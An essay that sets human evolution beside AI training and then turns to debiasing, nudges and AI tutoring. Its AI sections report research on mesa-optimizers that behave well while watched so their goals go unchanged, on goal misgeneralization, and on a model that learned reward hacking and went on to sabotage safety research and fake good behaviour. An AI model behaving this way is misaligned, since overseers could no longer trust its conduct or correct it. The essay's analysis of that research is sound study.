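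Narayanan and Kapoor would give the superforecasters more weight, because trained forecasters had done better than subject experts in earlier research. The results of questions that have since resolved weaken this argument for forecasts about AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on other tests, the superforecasters by more. Across all resolved questions, which covered many other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

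These results suggest that both groups should expect faster progress. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can underestimate how soon powerful AI will arrive and still be right about whether people will control it.

Some recent estimates are much higher than the tournament's. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk. Hubinger knows far more about recent AI systems than the forecasters could have in 2022, but his figure is one person's judgment, and he had no more past cases to base it on than they did.

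### Does uncertainty favour caution?

Bostrom has argued, in a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, that a risk estimate should allow for the chance that the assessment behind it is wrong. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is wrong and the risk is really 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original figure. The same reasoning can also lower an estimate. If an argument implies a 99% chance of doom, but there is an even chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is only 1%, the overall risk is 50%.

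In his article on the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI will rapidly become far more intelligent than people, Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim should be given a low probability until strong evidence supports it. But by "extraordinary" he means that the claim was improbable to begin with. Someone who disagrees about that has no reason to start with a low probability, and not knowing how likely the risk is doesn't show which of them is right.

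Even maximin doesn't always favour precautions. Suppose the $1 billion precaution is a ban on a new technology, and the ban might let a reckless rival develop it and cause the same disaster. The worst outcome is then a loss of $101 billion with the ban and $100 billion without it. Someone following maximin would therefore do nothing, however unlikely the rival is.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if such forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The $1 billion precaution would not meet the second condition unless it had other benefits, although it could prevent an average loss of $20 billion if the highest estimate is right. The same reader suggested also requiring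 policies to do good if the risk is high.

Another reader pointed out that you can't tell from a probability of doom what people are doing to prevent it. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A government deciding whether to pay for further precautions needs to know how much they would reduce the risk, which it can't learn from an estimate of the total risk.

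## Are humans in revolt against their genes, and what would that say about training AI?

No AI has ever permanently escaped human control, so writers on AI risk have looked for comparable cases elsewhere, most often in human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. These writers argue that developers could likewise train an AI for one goal and get a system that pursues another. Stanovich had already written about the gap between people's goals and what spreads their genes, but he wanted to widen it.

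### Replicators and vehicles

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins distinguished replicators, such as genes, which make copies of themselves, from vehicles, such as human bodies, which carry the replicators. A gene succeeds by increasing its share among rival genes. It doesn't want anything, but biologists use its "interests" as shorthand for whatever would spread it.

Stanovich argues in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) that we exist to copy our genes, and complains that most people think genes exist to copy us. A child gets half of each parent's genes, and the share halves with each generation, so after five generations it is 1/32. Dawkins thought it quite probable that Elizabeth II had none of the genes of her ancestor William the Conqueror. Genes can last for millions of years but bodies can't, so natural selection builds bodies that are good at spreading genes, even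 when this harms the body.

Behaviour that is good for a person, such as not walking off cliffs, usually helps their genes spread too. But suppose a rare gene makes people run into burning houses to save their siblings. A rescuer has a 50% chance of dying and saves three siblings who would otherwise have died. Each sibling has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, so a rescue saves 1.5 copies on average and loses 0.5. The gene will spread, though half the rescuers die. Contraception has the opposite effect, benefiting the person but reducing the number of gene copies they pass on.

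Stanovich thinks this conflict also takes place inside the mind. Fast, automatic processes, which he calls "the autonomous set of systems", mostly serve the genes, while slower analytic thinking can override these processes for the person's benefit. Prospect's *What drives the human?*, a review of the book, gives the example of declining to buy a chocolate bar, and adds that the automatic systems often prevail. Dawkins had written that only humans could rebel against their genes. Stanovich's "robot's rebellion" is a programme for doing so by learning to reason better and choosing one's own goals.

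It is hard to say which goals are a person's own. In her review of the book, Blackmore distinguishes the interests of the genes, the person, and memes (ideas that spread from mind to mind). A commenter on Muehlhauser's *Stanovich, ‘The Robot’s Rebellion’ (mini-review)* objected that a person's desires are products of genes, memes, chance and manipulation by others, which makes the person "quite a messy object to identify with".

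The rescuer probably loves her siblings, and would still want to save them after learning how evolution produced that love. Stanovich's later work suggests a way to decide such cases, by asking whether people endorse their desires on reflection. Smokers who wish they didn't smoke, for example, feel alienated from their own choices. In *Stanovich on CEV* (2012), Muehlhauser connected this with Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Reflective endorsement is a sensible test, but it makes the genes irrelevant, because a desire can pass or fail whatever its origin.

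### Do evolutionary psychologists confuse fitness with rationality?

In their 2003 chapter *Evolutionary versus instrumental goals*, Stanovich and his collaborator Richard West charged that evolutionary psychology misconceives human rationality. Instrumental rationality means achieving one's own goals. A mental process that evolution shaped to spread a person's genes may sometimes fail to serve that person's goals, so showing that an answer comes from an adaptation doesn't show that it is rational.

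Stanovich and West had some evidence from the Linda problem, on which 121 of 150 students broke the conjunction rule. Those 121 scored an average of 82 points lower than the other 29 on the SAT, an American university admissions test. The researchers suggested that more able students are better at overriding automatic answers that suit the genes.

The scores are a good reason to doubt that the common answer is the clever one. They are poor evidence of a conflict between people and their genes, because misjudging Linda's job doesn't lead anyone to have more children. Reading between the lines gives the wrong answer on a test of probability, but in conversation it helps both people and their genes. The mistake looks more like a good habit applied in the wrong place than something that benefits genes at a person's expense.

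The charge applies to Cosmides and Tooby, who judge a mental mechanism by how well it solves the problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced. It mostly doesn't apply to Gigerenzer's colleagues, who had answered a similar criticism three years earlier. Todd, Fiddick and Krauss (2000) wrote in *Ecological rationality and its contents* that their approach covers decisions in present environments "without privileging problems with fitness consequences". They judge a heuristic by whether it meets the user's practical goals, which can include things that matter little to most people's chances of having children, such as knowing which of two German cities is larger.

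The evolutionary psychologists DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick replied to Stanovich and West more directly in *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*. They argue that people evolved to make adaptive inferences, not logical ones, and that some biases evolved because one mistake can do more harm than another. A bias toward seeing snakes is useful, for example, because mistaking a stick for a snake wastes a second, but mistaking a snake for a stick can be fatal.

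This explains the bias well, but natural selection favored it for its effect on how many offspring our ancestors had. A woman of seventy has as much reason to avoid a snake as she ever had, though her death would now do much less to reduce the spread of her genes. Her inherited caution happens to serve her own interests, but Stanovich and West's point was that whether any other bias does is a separate question.

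### From ice cream to AI

In November 2007, Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on Overcoming Bias about the gap between what evolution selects for and what people want. One of them, "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers", takes its title from a line by Tooby and Cosmides. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to scarce calories, but it now leads people in rich countries to eat too much. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. In "Thou Art Godshatter", he described how selection for reproduction alone had given people many separate desires. The lesson for AI at that stage was mainly that human values are too varied to sum up in one simple goal.

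Evan Hubinger and colleagues turned this into an argument about training in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training adjusts a system until it scores well on what they call the base objective. The resulting system may itself search for plans that achieve an objective of its own, the mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ as long as they lead to the same behaviour during training. Humans are their example of a mismatch, with reproduction as the base objective. They also described a worse case, in which a system understands that it is in training and behaves well so that nobody changes its goal.

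Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the comparison central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that someone who knew only that evolution had favored people who found calories would not have predicted that people would enjoy sucralose, a sweetener without calories. They conclude that developers can't work out what an AI will want by looking at what they trained it to do.

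| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What shapes the mind | Natural selection | Training |
| What it rewards | Spreading genes | A high score |
| What the mind may want instead | Sweetness, sex, friendship | Something that went with a high score |
| When the difference shows | People invent sweeteners and contraception | The AI gains new abilities or meets new situations |
| Who loses | Genes | People |

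The last row shows that Stanovich hopes for what the AI risk writers fear, a robot that gets better at reflecting on its goals and pursuing them. For Stanovich, the robots are humans, and nobody suffers when a gene goes uncopied. The AI risk writers put humans in the position of the genes, but humans can suffer, so the better a robot with the wrong goals gets at this, the worse the outcome for the people who built it.

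The stories also differ on whether there is a revolt. Stanovich's dieter overrides an urge, but Yudkowsky's cookie eater doesn't override anything, because spreading her genes was never her goal. An AI could go wrong in the same way without turning against its training.

AI risk writers probably didn't get the argument from Stanovich. Yudkowsky took his slogan from Tooby and Cosmides, whom Stanovich accused of confusing fitness with people's goals. The slogan distinguishes between the two, and Tooby and Cosmides disagree with Stanovich about which should be the standard for good reasoning. A reader of Muehlhauser's review pointed to an Overcoming Bias discussion of Stanovich's book, but it took place in August 2008, nine months after Yudkowsky's essays. Yudkowsky and Stanovich could both have started from Dawkins.

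Muehlhauser did borrow from Stanovich, but for a different purpose. In *The Crazy Robot's Rebellion* (2011), he called himself "a crazy robot built as a vehicle for propagating genes" and recommended "military-grade rationality training", which might even help people survive an intelligence explosion. His review praised Stanovich's book as an introduction to "the first stage of Yudkowskian philosophy" and thought it lacked only a discussion of what to do when AI arrives. He didn't suggest in either piece that AI might rebel in the same way.

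### Is training like evolution?

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this argument, one speaker expects the goals of the first general AI to be nothing like what its makers trained it for. The other replies that this contradicts experience, since developers routinely and successfully train systems to do very specific tasks.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains why evolution and AI training might differ. Evolution shapes behaviour only indirectly, by building a brain that learns for itself, and it doesn't correct the brain for learning something that is bad for reproduction. Pope estimates that a brain updates itself at least twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in 20 years, while evolution makes one small adjustment per generation. In ordinary AI training, by contrast, developers adjust the system's behaviour directly and often.

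Pope also compares ancient and modern humans to two separate training runs, rather than to one AI before and after it leaves training. A trained AI carries what it learned into a new situation, but nobody alive today grew up on the savannah and then moved to a city with supermarkets. People now learn from modern surroundings from birth. To repeat evolution's failure, he says, developers would have to build a learner whose objective doesn't refer to human values, give it billions of times more computation than the process supervising it, and then leave it alone.

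Some writers also use the analogy to predict a "sharp left turn", the phrase in the title of Pope's essay. Human abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolution's standards, and these writers expect AI to make a similar leap, after which safety methods will fail. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. He calculates that if people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers have no comparable loss of learning to eliminate. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly by doing AI research, but he would rather study that directly than by analogy with evolution.

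Pope concluded that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison, because the mechanism is never quite the same. A reply in the comments defended Pope's claim that two cases can look alike but have causes so different that one provides no evidence about the other.

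Pope is right that we can't estimate a failure rate from evolution, because it is a single, peculiar case. But it does show that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a capable mind that wants other things.

His preferred comparison, with learning during a person's life, isn't entirely reassuring either. The driver who learned in southern California to ignore ice, and then drove north, did learn in one place and act in another. AI systems are in the same position whenever they encounter something that wasn't in their training.

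### Have people served their genes well?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell disputes the analogy by arguing that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolutionary standards. There are about eight billion people, far more than any other ape. He argues that if intelligent species often abandoned reproduction, we should find traces of them, such as ruined cities built by early elephants whose intelligence led them to stop breeding.

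The absence of ruined elephant cities proves little, because early elephants may never have been clever enough to build them. Humans are therefore the only example, and we don't yet know how our case will end. Contraceptive pills have been available only since 1960, and in more than half the world's countries women now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children needed to keep the population level. If women had 1.4 children each, every generation would be two thirds the size of the one before, and after five generations it would be about 13% of its original size.

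In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Yudkowsky emphasized this delay. People went on reproducing for thousands of years after they began farming, so an observer in 1900 would have agreed with Cannell. The break came later, along with a burst of new technology.

If a strong desire for children is partly inherited, people who have it will leave more descendants, and the population could grow again through natural selection. Developers can also correct an AI system that has gone wrong, but only while they control it.

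### Goals that fail to generalise

Experiments on AI are better evidence than either side's reading of prehistory. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

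Pope expected that training an AI to do something in one situation would mainly make it do similar things in similar situations, though he warned that less direct effects might be harder to predict. Jan Betley and colleagues found an exception in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. It then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The model didn't do this when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class.

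Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result later that year in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

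These results support the claim that developers can get something they didn't train for, but not the stronger claim that the outcome is unrelated to the training. The agent ran right because the coin had been on the right in training, and the researchers could change what the language models learned by changing a few words of explanation.

### A heuristic out of its environment

Gigerenzer's school would describe the sweet tooth as a heuristic, "eat what tastes sweet", that uses sweetness as a cue to calories. The cue was good when sweet things were mostly ripe fruit and honey, but it is useless for sucralose. Similarly, "run right" was a perfect rule for finding the coin until somebody moved it. We can explain both failures without a rebellion or a hidden purpose.

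This description helps developers decide where to look for failures. They can list the cues that always accompanied success in training, separate them, and see which one the system follows, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. They can also try to prevent these failures by varying the cues during training.

People use some cues only as a means to something else, but value others for themselves. A shopper who trusts a familiar brand of batteries will usually drop it once she learns that its batteries are bad, because she was using the brand only to find good ones. Someone who learns that sucralose has no calories goes on enjoying it, and may prefer it for that reason. The taste for sweetness may have evolved because it led people to calories, but the person wants the sweetness itself.

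An AI that has learned a bad rule is much less dangerous if it treats the rule as the shopper treats her brand, because it will change once someone shows it the mistake. If it wants the cue for its own sake, showing it the mistake won't change its behavior, and Omohundro's argument that an AI would protect its goals begins to apply. The two kinds of AI can behave identically in training. Developers could try to tell them apart by letting the AI discover that a cue no longer works and watching whether it stops following the cue. This test would fail in the case Hubinger and colleagues feared most, because an AI that knew it was being watched could stop following the cue until the test was over.

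## Is judgment better improved by removing biases or by building skills?

A canteen that wants its customers to eat less sugar can try three things. It can run a course that explains why people crave sugar and trains customers to notice and resist the urge. It can teach them a rule, such as putting back anything whose label shows more than 15 grams of sugar per 100 grams. Or it can move the fruit next to the till and the cakes to the back, without teaching customers anything.

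The course is an example of debiasing, which tries to remove a known error. The rule is a boost, a skill or tool that people can apply themselves. Moving the cakes is a nudge, which changes how options are presented without forbidding any. Debiasing and nudging both assume that something is wrong with the reasoner, but nudging doesn't try to correct it. Boosting assumes that the reasoner and the task are badly matched, and that a better rule or a clearer presentation of the facts will fix this.

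In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling nudges and boosts apart by removing the intervention and seeing whether the effect lasts. If a canteen returns its cakes to their original place, people will probably buy them again, but customers who have learned to read labels can still do so in any shop. Herzog and Hertwig's 2025 review, *Boosting*, adds the political argument that nudges work in people's interests only if their designers are benevolent.

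### A detective game

US intelligence agencies had a practical reason to want debiasing, because before the 2003 invasion of Iraq their analysts had discounted evidence that the country had no weapons of mass destruction. The agencies' research arm later paid for training games and videos, which Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested on people recruited in Pittsburgh.

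The researchers randomly assigned each person to play a game for about an hour or watch a video for half an hour. In one game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes judgments that invite biased answers. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player gets feedback on their own answers and some practice problems. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances, and the belief that one is less biased than one's peers. The second covered anchoring, representativeness and the assumption that other people think and feel as one does oneself. Scores for biased answers fell by these amounts:

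| Training | Experiment 1, at once | After 8 weeks | Experiment 2, at once | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 46% | 35% | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 19% | 20% | 26% | 19% |

The laboratory sessions had 243 and 238 participants, and about four fifths of them completed the follow-up tests. Psychologists usually express such changes as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For the game, d was still above 1.1 at both follow-ups.

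These figures probably overstate the effect of the training. Everyone received either the game or the video, so the experiments compare people only with their own earlier scores. Some would have done better on a second test without training, if only because they had worked out what the researchers were looking for. Some of the scoring is also generous. One score measures how much less biased people think they are than others, and they can reduce it just by rating themselves less favorably, which need not improve their decisions.

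The comparison between the game and the video is fairer, because people were assigned to them at random. In the first experiment, the video was better at teaching people to recognise biases. Scores on a recognition test rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 with the video, and from 36 to 59 with the game. But the game players' own judgments improved more. Naming a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it, as Yudkowsky had feared when he warned readers about learning the names of biases.

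### The racing team

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the same detective game would help people who didn't know anyone was measuring their biases. Business students at HEC Paris played the game on dates they chose. They also solved a case about a racing team in one of their ordinary classes, and nobody told them it was connected to the game.

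Each student had to decide whether the team should race or withdraw. The prize money favoured racing unless the engine was likely to fail. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed before, with no clear pattern. A second graph showed the temperatures of the races without failures. Students had to compare the two graphs to see that the engine was almost certain to fail on a day this cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

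Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race. Of the 182 who had, 58.8% did. The full text of the article calls this a 29% reduction, but the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal's website gives 19%, which fits the data:

(72.2 − 58.8) ÷ 72.2 = 19%

Most of the trained students still got it wrong. Those who had played 11 days earlier did slightly better than those who had played six or seven weeks earlier, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

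Because the students picked their own dates, better decision makers may have signed up earlier. The trained group scored a little higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who played within a day of the case. In that group, 50% of the trained students and 86% of the untrained chose to race. These results make selection a less likely explanation, though 50 students is a small group.

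It is less clear what the students learned. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but they didn't write significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. They may have become warier of the tempting option without becoming better at reading the evidence. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't explain the result, but a second case in which racing was the right choice would have been a better test.

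Sellier and colleagues present their result as an answer to critics who fear that debiasing will damage useful heuristics. But a single case in which the tempting answer is wrong can't show whether it does. If the training made people 13.4 points less likely to choose the tempting option in every case, and that option were right 70% of the time, untrained people would be right in 0.7 × 72.2 + 0.3 × 27.8 = 59% of cases, and trained people in only 0.7 × 58.8 + 0.3 × 41.2 = 54%. Gigerenzer's school would want to know how often the tempting option is right outside the classroom, and the experiment didn't measure this. The researchers acknowledged in PsyPost that their findings came from a single field experiment.

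### What the average course achieves

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Students trained to reduce biases improved by an average of 0.26 standard deviations more than students without such training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, where 50% would mean no effect.

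The average effect of 0.26 is far below the effects of the detective game, perhaps partly because Morewedge and colleagues' experiments had no untrained group. Representativeness was among the biases that seemed hard to overcome in the meta-analysis, but it showed the largest improvement in the second Pittsburgh experiment. Even 0.26 may be too high, because Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of distorted results, and they saw some risk that failed trials had gone unpublished. They could not tell whether the benefits extended beyond the classroom.

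According to a University of Queensland statement, *Change my mind* (2025), training on a range of biases helped most. A newer trial suggests that covering many biases isn't enough. *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention* (Stoycheff, Baruh and Cemalcılar, 2026) tested short videos about 21 biases on 1,038 people. The effect was 0.51 for teachers and 0.11 for learners.

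### An hour of training for forecasters

Predictions about real events provide a better test, because we can later check who was right. Between 2011 and 2015, US intelligence agencies sponsored four forecasting tournaments. The Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams, recruited volunteers and randomly chose which of them to train. Each year the volunteers could make forecasts on 100 to 150 questions, such as whether anyone would impose a no-fly zone over Syria by a certain date.

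The project measured accuracy by the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the other). A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11%.

A 10% improvement is a modest gain on any one question. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A 10% improvement would lower that to 0.162, the same as if they had said 71.5%. The gain adds up over hundreds of questions, and an hour is not much time to spend on it.

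The result also avoids the problem with the racing case. The tournament questions were not chosen to make intuition fail, so training that only made people suspicious of their first thoughts would have lowered their scores whenever those thoughts were right. But the volunteers were unusual. In the last two years, 83% were men and about two thirds reported some graduate education. The analysis also left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer in a year.

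The training that Chang and colleagues call "cognitive-debiasing" included a discussion of common biases, but much of it taught people the skills of looking up how often similar events have happened, averaging independent estimates, and adjusting a forecast in proportion to the strength of new evidence. Nobody knows how much each part contributed, and Chang and colleagues leave that question to future work.

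Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training forecasters, putting them in teams, and grouping the best ones together all improved accuracy. The last two methods change who people work with, so they fit Gigerenzer's emphasis on the environment at least as well as they fit the idea of repairing the mind.

### Teaching people to redraw the problem

In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared two ways of teaching people to solve problems like the one about mammograms. A computer tutorial taught one group to put the probabilities into Bayes' formula and the other to turn them into natural frequencies, which shorten the calculation. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems about equally well, but the frequency group improved more at first and kept more of the improvement when retested weeks later.

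One likely reason is that a formula is hard to reconstruct once someone forgets which number goes on top, whereas imagining 1,000 women lets them work out again how many are ill and how many test positive.

People can also apply the skill to harder problems. Hoffrage and colleagues gave people a short lesson that covered only problems with one test and two possible results, positive or negative. Afterwards, people solved 40% of problems about a test with three possible results, and 81% of problems about two tests. Outside psychology research, the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, recommends natural frequencies, and the British school syllabus includes them.

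This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches, but it isn't quite one, because both of Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's groups learned a skill and both had to reach the answer that Bayes' rule gives. The experiment is good evidence that some skills last longer than others. It doesn't show whether an hour of training with frequencies would help a doctor more than an hour of the detective game, which teaches something else.

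### Three questions about a heart attack

Other boosts dispense with probabilities. A fast-and-frugal tree is a short list of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the decision. Lee Green and David Mehr described the best-known example in 1997. Doctors at a hospital in Michigan were sending about 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, which left it crowded with people who didn't need to be there. The tree works like this:

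1. Does the electrocardiogram show a particular change, in what doctors call the ST segment? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, a regular bed will do.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of a few other warning signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, choose coronary care, and if not, a regular bed.

A man with chest pain, no change in the ST segment and a heart attack five years ago goes to coronary care at the third question, because of the earlier heart attack. A woman with no ST change whose main complaint is breathlessness gets a regular bed after two questions, even if she has had a heart attack too. As with take-the-best, later facts can't outweigh the one that ended the search.

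The order of the questions also determines which mistakes the tree makes. Because the first question can only send people to coronary care, the tree will catch some heart attacks that a different order would miss, but will also lead to some unnecessary admissions. A doctor can see and question this trade-off more easily than in a formula with dozens of weights. But a tree fitted to one hospital's patients may do worse on another's, so someone has to test it on new patients first.

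### Do nudges work?

Gigerenzer thinks the case for nudging depends on the claim that biases are too persistent to correct, and he also doubts that nudges do much good. He cites a meta-analysis of 212 studies that found a small-to-medium effect. When other researchers corrected it for journals' tendency to publish successes, they found no benefit in any area of life.

Gigerenzer's main example is organ donation. Morewedge and colleagues cite it as a success of nudging, because donation rates appear to be far higher in countries that treat everyone as a donor unless they opt out. Gigerenzer replies that these are rates of *potential* donors. A comparison of 17 countries with opt-out rules and 18 with opt-in rules found no difference in actual donations, and a study of five countries that switched to opt-out found that donations did not rise. Spain has the highest rate in the world, but its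 rate rose substantially only after the government paid hospitals for the necessary facilities, organised a transplant network and trained staff to talk to families.

He is persuasive about organ donation, but his broader conclusion is less secure because an average near zero can include some nudges that work. In one study that Morewedge and colleagues describe, university employees were 36% more likely to get a flu vaccination when given an appointment they could cancel than when given a link to book one. The researchers counted vaccinations rather than intentions. The same correction might also shrink the reported effects of boosts and debiasing courses.

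Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining training with nudges and better incentives rather than choosing between them. This seems sensible for decisions like flu vaccination, where people mostly agree on the goal. Training has a clearer advantage when a person will face many different decisions, since nobody can rearrange all of them in advance.

### A course both schools could claim

A critical thinking class at a large American university spends a semester on five rules, including that correlation alone doesn't establish a cause and that money already lost shouldn't count in a decision. The teachers introduce each rule with an easy case, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Most students see the mistake at once. They commit to the rule and learn a jingle for it, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls". For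 the rest of the semester they practise spotting where the rule applies in harder cases, such as whether capital punishment deters crime.

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared these students with others taking different philosophy classes, 397 in all. The trained students made fewer errors on four of the five rules, with effect sizes above 0.8 that lasted at least 16 months. They showed no such improvement on the gambler's fallacy, perhaps because its rule is easy to confuse with another rule in the course, that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The students had chosen their own classes, so some of the difference could come from who signed up. But the researchers did check whether the trained students had merely become more sceptical, which was not done in the racing experiment.

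Bishop and colleagues call this debiasing. It is a boost by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test, because the students kept the skill long after the class ended. The detective game also passes, if its effects are real. The labels overlap in the other direction too, since Chang and colleagues list frequency formats among the known debiasing techniques.

The schools still differ over when a rule applies. In one of the easy cases, somebody opens the first of three envelopes, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the other two. The class treats this as a mistake. Simon's house seller also accepts the first good offer, but may lose a lot by waiting for another buyer, whereas the person with the envelopes loses nothing by looking in the others. Bishop and colleagues accept that weighing every alternative is impractical when somebody is choosing socks for the gym or jumping out of the way of a train.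 A course designed by Gigerenzer's school would probably make that the main lesson and have students practice distinguishing cases like the envelopes from cases like the house sale.

The Center for Applied Rationality also mixed the two approaches. Its workshops drew on research about biases but taught many skills, such as imagining that a plan has already failed and asking what went wrong. For its 2015 longitudinal study, the center surveyed participants before a workshop and again about a year later, and they reported modest improvements, including in life satisfaction. The study had no control group, and people who sign up for such a workshop may be about to change their lives anyway. It also relied mainly on self-reports, so it is weak evidence about whether participants' judgment improved.

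### Do AI assistants teach or replace?

People can now ask a language model for help with a judgment, and testing them without it is a good way to see what they have learned. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody had it. Another version gave hints, prepared with teachers' help, instead of answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

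The ordinary version therefore replaced a skill the students would otherwise have built. The other version avoided most of the harm but didn't leave them better at mathematics, so neither was a boost.

Replacing a skill isn't always a loss. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) found that people with a GPT-4 assistant made forecasts about a quarter more accurate than those of people with a weaker model that gave no predictions. That is more than twice the gain from the Good Judgment Project's training, and GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026. People who will always have the assistant may not need the training, though they would still need some judgment of their own to notice when its forecast is wrong. The participants kept the assistant throughout the experiment, so we don't know whether they learned anything.
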